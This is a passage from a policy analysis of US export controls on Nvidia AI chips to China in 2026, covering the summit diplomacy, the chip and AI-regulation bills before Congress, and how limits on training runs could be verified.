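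The January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half of each chip's US sales, which Khawam puts at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. That is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Exporters also had to certify that their customers had checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could verify the certifications once the chips were inside China.

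The licences came in May, and Beijing then became the bottleneck:

- **July:** Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were negligible, as Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported.
- **August:** China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.
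- **August to October:** Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its quarter ending on 25 October.
- **17 November:** Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on Kress's announcement carried by AsiaOne, also reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion comes to about $600 million, far more than the H20 deal raised but small relative to US-China trade.

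The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump official who runs the export control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

On 16 November the administration tightened the controls again. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) explains that the new rules require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They also close a major loophole in the earlier rules by barring Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

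The timing had more to do with American politics than with anything China had done in the talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, and Congress was asking how many chips had reached China through a Singapore company called Megaspeed. The rules came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China objected but still extended its pause on mineral curbs the following week. So far, the president has been able to tighten the controls during a truce without ending the truce.

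### Did Beijing expect the controls to last?

Chinese officials have behaved as though American chips were desirable but dangerous to rely on. In July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. After Trump allowed H200 sales to China, they called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. They later approved some purchases, reportedly on condition that the companies also buy Chinese chips.

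Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers are so short of compute. Others see it as industrial policy. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", and that China would stay committed to developing its own chips. The two explanations are compatible. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks China wants to make its own chips and get the best foreign ones in the meantime.

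China's investment in chips does not show whether Beijing expected permanent controls or repeated changes in US policy, because either expectation would lead it to build its own industry. In May 2024 China set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two rounds combined. But it had launched the first round in 2014, eight years before Biden's controls.

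Beijing's refusal to buy is equally ambiguous. Beijing may expect Washington to relax the controls further, or it may expect American supply to stay unreliable. Suppose an observer considers these explanations equally likely and thinks Beijing would hold back purchases 60% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. Seeing Beijing hold back would then raise the observer's probability for the first explanation only from 50% to about 55%.

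Choices that make sense under only one expectation would be better evidence. In November 2025, days after the truce, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Removing working chips is an expensive way to improve a bargaining position, so this looks like distrust of American supply or a firm preference for domestic industry. The August import terms suggest the same, because keeping most H200s outside the mainland let Chinese companies use them without displacing Chinese chips at home.

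If Beijing is only holding out for better chips, it should import freely once Washington offers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, but nobody has tested this. Internal Chinese records comparable to the Politburo transcript on the Soviet exit tax could also settle the question, but historians are unlikely to see them for decades.

Beijing probably regards both the restrictions and the relief as temporary, which weakens both Washington's threat to restrict chips and its promise to supply them. The policy reversals are not the only cause of Beijing's doubts, since Chinese leaders wanted chip independence long before 2022. But banning H20 sales in April 2025 and allowing them again in July can hardly have persuaded those leaders that either decision would last.

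### The summits and the AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments' accounts of the meetings have rarely matched. After the Beijing summit, the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year through 2028, while the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced mutual tariff cuts. Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had not mentioned tariffs and the ministry had given no specifics. The May talks produced no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

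Senate Democrats tried to limit what Trump could offer in September. Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, said on 23 September that Trump "must draw a hard line", and called him the first president to have negotiated away export controls. Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by legislation instead of leaving it to talks that included technology executives, and said that Huang should be "nowhere near" the negotiations. They also pressed Republicans to vote on the chip bills. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let critical technologies go abroad, Roll Call reported. A negotiator following Schelling's reasoning would have welcomed senators who made concessions look impossible, but the White House, at least in public, treated them as opponents.

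Trump played down the talks on AI before they began. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and saying that China agreed. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Officials had in fact just held a first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

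At the summit, the two governments committed in writing to a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both governments would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) kept to "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

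In Shenzhen on 19 November the leaders went further in speech than on paper:

| Commitment | Who announced it | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments | Yes, with the next meeting due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | Yes, without defining an incident |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump | Not in China's account of the meeting |
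| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent | Not in China's account of the meeting |

Trump gave no details of the guardrails, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum" and other reports call "joint". On the same day he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent counted the military understanding among the trip's main achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for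 continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for human control. This is compatible with what the Americans described but commits China to much less.

Neither Xinhua's list from September nor its account of the November meeting mentions chips, so there is no written sign that Washington is trading compute for limits on how China develops AI. If the two governments ever attempt that exchange, they will start from promises they have not yet worded the same way. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as reassurance, but it also limits the promise to their time in office, and his term ends in January 2029.

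### The case for discretion and the case against it

Supporters of presidential discretion argue that it lets the government respond as quickly as a dispute develops. The suspension of the affiliates rule began 11 days after Trump and Xi agreed to it. If a law had required a 30-day congressional review first, some of China's October controls would have taken effect on 8 November, before Washington could suspend the rule. A president can also tighten controls quickly, as Trump did in November 2026.

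They also think the best controls change with the market. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argues that the United States has more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, and that strict controls hand customers to Huawei and other Chinese makers. Lutnick made the same case more bluntly in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Beijing's import restrictions have so far denied Washington much of that leverage, and remarks like Lutnick's probably made Chinese officials more determined to refuse it.

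Critics reply that presidential discretion invites pressure. Khawam writes that the H20 reversal gave Beijing a "tactical opening", and the better offer that followed suggests that holding out can work. Sacks might answer that the H20 had become too weak to compete with Huawei's chips, which would justify a stronger one whatever Beijing did. Pressure from companies is easier to document. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, and Trump haggled with him over the government's share of revenue. When the 15% deal emerged in August 2025, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, warned against giving the government a financial incentive to license such sales. McGuire wants Congress to codify the limits on the most advanced chips to prevent "backsliding".

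There is less evidence for the argument about allies. In 2023, when US policy looked settled, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their chipmaking machines, at some cost to their companies. A government considering a similar step today has to allow for the chance that the United States will trade away its own controls a few months later.

The US affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent company was on the US blacklist. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of chips, and within six weeks the US suspended the rule. The Dutch suspended their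 order on 19 November. They said they had acted because of bad management at Nexperia, not American pressure, so the case does not prove that the US reversal stranded an ally, but officials elsewhere could easily read it that way.

A statute might reassure allies that the United States will not change course, but it would not necessarily get them to adopt similar controls. The Dutch government has objected to one of the current bills, which would apply American controls to chipmaking equipment from allied countries that refused to impose their own.

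## The chip bills of 2026, clause by clause

The MATCH Act, which worries the Dutch government, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Leaders in Congress have agreed to put it into this year's defence bill with two others. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most capable AI chips to China and give Congress time to object to sales of weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check that their chips have not ended up in the wrong country. All three would limit what Trump can offer Xi, to very different degrees.

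### How the bills got into the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one clause can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. Members therefore like to attach measures that the White House opposes, though this can fail. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. According to Khawam, negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill that December after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

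The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 and had approved versions of all three bills by July. Jim Banks, the Republican senator who wrote the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version of AI OVERWATCH on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren and two other senators from each party. In mid-July Senate leaders prepared to add all three bills to their defence bill (Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a Punchbowl News report on his website). Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, with a disputed voter eligibility law attached (Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)).

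House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The last holdout, Republican Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, first backed the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which partly relays Bloomberg, adds that leaders needed no further approvals. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the details could still change.

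The White House seems to have kept its position on the package private. Its officials gave feedback on the measures to congressional staff in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" for sales of older Nvidia chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

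The table combines the published bill texts with changes reporters have described. The last column compares each clause with the outcomes bargaining theory predicts.

| Clause | Who could change or lift it | How fast | Nearest bargaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chips more capable than the H200 | Only Congress at first, then the Commerce Department with other agencies | 18 months at the earliest | No deal on these chips, then close to the president's free choice |
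| Review of licences for H200-class chips | The president, unless two-thirds of both chambers object | 30 days, or 60 in summer | A deal can survive although most members oppose it |
| Location checks on exported chips | The commerce secretary, by waiver | 30 days after telling Congress | Hardly changes the pressure on China, but makes some promises easier to check |
| Controls on allies' chipmaking equipment | US agencies, once the ally adopts its own controls | 150 days for allies to align | A threat with a clear way out |

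### The ban on the most capable chips

According to Khawam, the House version of AI OVERWATCH sorts chips into two groups. "Covered" chips are about as capable as the H200, and the Commerce Department could still license them. "Restricted" chips are more capable, like Nvidia's Blackwell line, and the department would have to refuse every application to send them to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The president could not grant a waiver, even in an emergency.

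Any chip that a company first markets after 1 January 2026 would also be banned if it met the lower standard. Nvidia could not respond as it did to earlier rules, by designing a new chip just below the top limit. The H200 and its contemporaries would therefore be the best chips a president could offer China, and the offer would lose value every year as newer chips came out. Even the older H20 might be covered. The Senate bill includes thresholds for how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory, starting at 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20 reaches about 4,000.

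News reports describe a ban of "at least 18 months", but in the House bill the ban has no expiry date. The time limit applies to the technical thresholds, which the department could not change until 24 months after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. Punchbowl reported in July that senators had cut the period to 18 months. After that, the U.S. Senate text would let the department change the thresholds if it:

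- consulted the relevant committees of Congress
- sent them an updated strategy, prepared with other agencies and the director of national intelligence
- won a majority vote on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where officials from several departments settle licensing disputes.

The House version also requires a finding that the change would not harm national security. These conditions would slow a president down, but the officials who vote and write the findings all work for him. Presidents raised the limits on computer exports for years with reports that GAO found inadequate, and these conditions would not make the reports any better.

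The six months that senators cut from the freeze matter because Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029. With a 24-month freeze, his officials could have raised the thresholds before he left only if they had submitted the strategy by 20 January 2027, a few weeks after the bill could become law. With an 18-month freeze, they would have until 20 July 2027. If the final text keeps this design, Trump could offer Xi Blackwell chips in his last months in office, and China would have a reason to wait because it could work out the date in advance.

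Waiting would hurt China, though. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that lobbies for a tougher China policy, cites McGuire's estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, the harm would grow each month the ban lasts. The ban would put pressure on Beijing for about a year and a half, and no president could lift it in that time to reward a concession.

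The House bill would also leave the tightest controls in place if the administration did nothing. That differs from the Iran and Russia sanctions laws, which presidents escaped by never finishing an investigation or never making a finding. Under this bill, the Commerce Department would have to deny all licences for covered chips until 14 days after it delivered the strategy, and the clock on the thresholds would not start until then.

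Congress has overridden a president's export policy on China in this way before. In 1998, after allegations that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter arms export rules. European manufacturers began building satellites without American parts, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one that the French-Italian company Thales Alenia had made for a Chinese operator. Congress did not let the president loosen the rules until January 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China. The 14-year wait supports Khawam's warning that inertia can keep a ban in force after the reason for it has gone. AI chips are harder to replace than satellites were, so the harm from a similar delay might come more slowly.

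### The 30-day review and the record on arms sales

For covered chips, the department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days before approving a licence. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the licence, but the president could veto the resolution.

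The clause copies the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which requires 30 days' notice of major arms sales, or 15 days when the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally. None of the roughly 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales has blocked a sale.

Opponents came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan took the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the deal and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to bypass congressional review of 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against them, he vetoed all three, and no attempt to override him won more than 46 votes in the Senate.

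The Stinger concession shows how Congress can change a sale it cannot stop. Its committees can also win changes during the State Department's informal consultations, which usually last 20 to 40 days, but no law requires the department to follow the committees' advice. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a committee's objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, and members' only remedy was another resolution.

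The Commerce Department has no comparable habit of consultation on chips, and Khawam doubts that one will develop while the administration opposes the policy behind the bill. Democrats will chair both committees from January 2027. Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, would probably chair that committee. She wants to stop these sales, so a Trump official would have little to gain by showing her a licence early. The chip bill improves on the arms law in one respect, since it has no emergency exception that would let a president lawfully skip the 30 days, as Trump did in 2019.

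The review would mainly change who knew about a licence and when. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released details of chip licences that the Commerce Department had granted by 11 May. According to ABC News, the department had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, which had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. With a review, members could have argued about those numbers before the approvals instead of six months later.

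Beijing could also learn from such an argument how long the relief might last. If a resolution won 57 votes in the Senate, as the one on Rusal did, the sale would go ahead, but Chinese buyers would know that most senators wanted to block it. The House version goes further and terminates all existing licences for covered chips, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Nvidia has already stopped shipping H200s to China, so Chinese companies would lose little hardware, but they would see that Congress, as well as the next president, can cancel what Trump has granted.

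### Location checks

The latest available text of the Chip Security Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Republican Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips that leave the United States. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. On-site audits or regular statements from a trusted American company that it still has all its chips could qualify.

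The text also allows software that estimates a chip's location by exchanging signals with a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow answer proves much less, since a poor connection would also cause one.

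This method locates the chip but doesn't identify who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents computing time on a chip in Singapore would pass the test. The remote-access language that Republican Senator Dave McCormick wants in the package would cover that case, as the Commerce Department's November rule already does for large quantities of chips.

The commerce secretary could waive the whole section after sending Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The grounds are fairly narrow, because the secretary would have to find that the checks hurt American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave a problem with foreign competitors that other export powers have failed to solve. Congress would have no special procedure for objecting.

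The text neither requires nor forbids a mechanism that would impair a chip, such as a remote "kill switch". This affects whether a buyer can rely on a promise of chips. A buyer who fears that Washington could turn the chips off will treat them as temporary, while a chip that nobody can disable remains useful whatever the next president does. But Chinese officials may not believe that a tracking device does only what Washington says. They summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and a legal requirement to track chips would give them a better argument for refusing American ones.

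The department would also have to report on whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries under easier rules. The clause is probably meant for the Gulf and South-East Asia, but it could also support a deal with China in which Washington sold chips in return for reliable evidence of where they were and who had them.

### Allies and chipmaking equipment

China cannot expand its own chip production quickly without foreign machines, and the most advanced come from the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. The MATCH Act would give their governments a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the House committee's text from April, sets out the steps:

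1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify the equipment that no Chinese company makes in volume at a comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to restrict sales of that equipment and to require licences for servicing it.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has done so or send Congress a list of those that have not.
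4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to equipment from the countries on the list.

The department could regulate a Dutch machine because the bill would claim jurisdiction over foreign products that contain any controlled American content or are made with American technology. The secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the State, Defense and Energy secretaries agreed and the ally was taking verifiable steps. According to Faisal, the version in the defence package allows only 150 days. In return, negotiators softened the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

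This threat is better designed than those in most of the sanctions laws. The ally knows exactly what to do, its own government can do it, and the American controls can end without another vote in Congress. But the bill weakens its promise by saying that the agencies "may" lift the controls if an ally complies, while they "shall" restore them within 60 days if the ally later relaxes its own rules. An ally that complied could still be under American controls because an official in Washington preferred to keep them. The law would expire after five years.

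The Netherlands has a lot at stake, since ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An ally might also respond by removing American parts from its products, as Europe's satellite makers did. This would take ASML many years, because its American factories make some of its most important components.

The MATCH Act would also make it harder to offer China access to equipment as a concession in talks. The bill sets a presumption of denial for licences, which is weaker than a ban. But the agencies would have to certify every year that the presumption was still in place, and a president who wanted to ease it would first have to justify the change to the allies he had just forced to adopt it. China would also have to persuade the Japanese and Dutch governments to ease their own controls.

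### What supporters and opponents want

The bills' sponsors present them as help for Trump. Banks said that AI OVERWATCH would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy" (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). His office says the bill codifies the president's own rule on the H200 (Senator Jim Banks, 2026). This is partly true, since the January rule already requires exporters to meet similar conditions, but the rule leaves Trump free to change them. The sponsors' more substantial argument is about quantity. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

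Some American AI developers also want the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam notes that these developers' commercial interests differ from Nvidia's, since they compete with Chinese companies that would use the chips.

The technology industry opposed all three bills in July, but its opposition began earlier. Banks told a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. In January around a dozen conservative influencers attacked AI OVERWATCH within two days, in similar words, and two of them made the same typo. Nobody has shown who organised the campaign.

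By December Nvidia had less reason to fight the bills, since it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. On 30 November it said that specialised AI data-centre companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which American officials could audit. Jensen Huang, its former chief executive, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Beijing's refusal to buy has thus weakened the American company with the strongest interest in looser export controls. If Chinese officials held back purchases to win better chips, the tactic may have helped produce a law that bans those chips.

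Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but it would probably have done so whatever their chances. A change in its offers before the vote would be better evidence that it expects them to pass. Trump and Xi plan to meet in Florida this month, possibly while the defence bill is in its final stages. The Jackson-Vanik amendment was also most useful as a threat before Congress had settled the terms.

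Trump could tell Xi that he will get a better deal now than after the bill becomes law. He cannot easily offer to stop it, because a veto would also reject about $1.15 trillion of defence spending, and Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the defence bill. The end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 helps him slightly, because a bill that has not become law by then dies. He could also sign the bill and decline to enforce parts of it, as he declined to enforce the TikTok law.

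### Bills that would bind American developers

Chip controls limit what China can build. If the two governments ever exchange limits on AI development itself, Washington will also have to promise restraint by American companies. Three proposals in Congress could give that promise a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

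| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart | What Washington could promise with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards | To block a model it judges dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before the release of an advanced model | That no such model goes on sale without a government decision |
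| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for developers, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | To slow development, once the law takes effect |

Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to the promise China would want most. The MONITOR Act controls release, so a company could train a much stronger model and use it in its own research for months without asking permission. Those months would especially worry Beijing, since the company could use the model to build the next one.

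The SAFE AI Act would allow but not require the government to limit the growth of AI capabilities. As with chip controls, a Chinese negotiator would ask whether the president will still want the limit next year. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, and he would have to sign any of these bills or see Congress override him. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only after 18 months, so a law passed in the middle of 2027 would barely constrain anyone before Trump leaves office.

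Some parts of the act would be harder for a president to disable. A developer would be liable if its model took an unintended action that harmed a third party, and private plaintiffs could sue without the attorney general's permission. The Cuba lawsuits suggest that companies take this risk seriously. State laws would also stay in force if federal officials lost interest. These clauses would give companies a reason to be careful, but careful companies can still develop AI very quickly, so liability could support a promise about safety better than one about speed.

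China would also need to see whether the United States was keeping its word. Evaluators inside American companies would report to the American government, and their most useful findings would be secret. China would learn something from court cases, congressional hearings and employees who talk to reporters. These sources make an American law easier for outsiders to monitor than a Chinese one, but they would reveal much less than the inspections Iran accepted in 2015.

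A law could make restraint much more believable if it set a specific limit, barred the president from suspending that limit alone, and let an outside body confirm compliance. None of the proposals does all three. Congress would be most reluctant to allow outside inspection, because inspectors could also learn trade secrets. It would also want the American limit to end automatically if China broke its own, much as UN sanctions on Iran could return without a new vote.

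### What China could offer that Washington can check

Xi cannot make his promises more credible by having the National People's Congress pass a law, because the legislature would repeal it if he asked. His promises are credible only if outsiders can check them or if China would lose something valuable by breaking them.

Mineral exports are the simplest thing for China to offer, because American manufacturers know whether their magnets have arrived and customs data show the quantities every month. The two sides could exchange each quarter's deliveries for a quarter's chip licences, so neither would risk much at a time. The 30-day review would still allow this, since the Commerce Department could notify Congress of the next quarter's licences while the current deliveries were arriving. But China can stop shipments as easily as Washington can stop licences, and mineral exports are no substitute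 for limits on AI.

Limits on very large training runs would be more comparable, and outsiders could check some of them because such runs need so much hardware. Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 calculations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At this rate, a developer with 300,000 H200s would need about 97 days to reach the limit. With their servers and cooling, those chips would draw roughly 400 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Satellite images and electricity data could probably reveal a site like that.

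A developer could split the work among smaller sites, or train an equally capable model with fewer calculations once its methods improved. To catch this, each side would need an inventory of the other's advanced chips. The Chip Security Act's mechanisms could supply one for American chips in China, and for the H200s that Chinese companies already keep outside the mainland. They would not cover Huawei's processors, which make up a growing share of China's supply. Beijing would have to declare its factories' output of those processors and let inspectors into its data centres.

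The precedent is discouraging, because China was slow to allow the computer inspections it had agreed to in 1998. But later sales did not depend on those inspections, whereas a new agreement could release each batch of chips only after inspectors had checked the previous batch. It could also make inspections mutual by letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which neither the chip bills nor the three proposals for American developers would permit.
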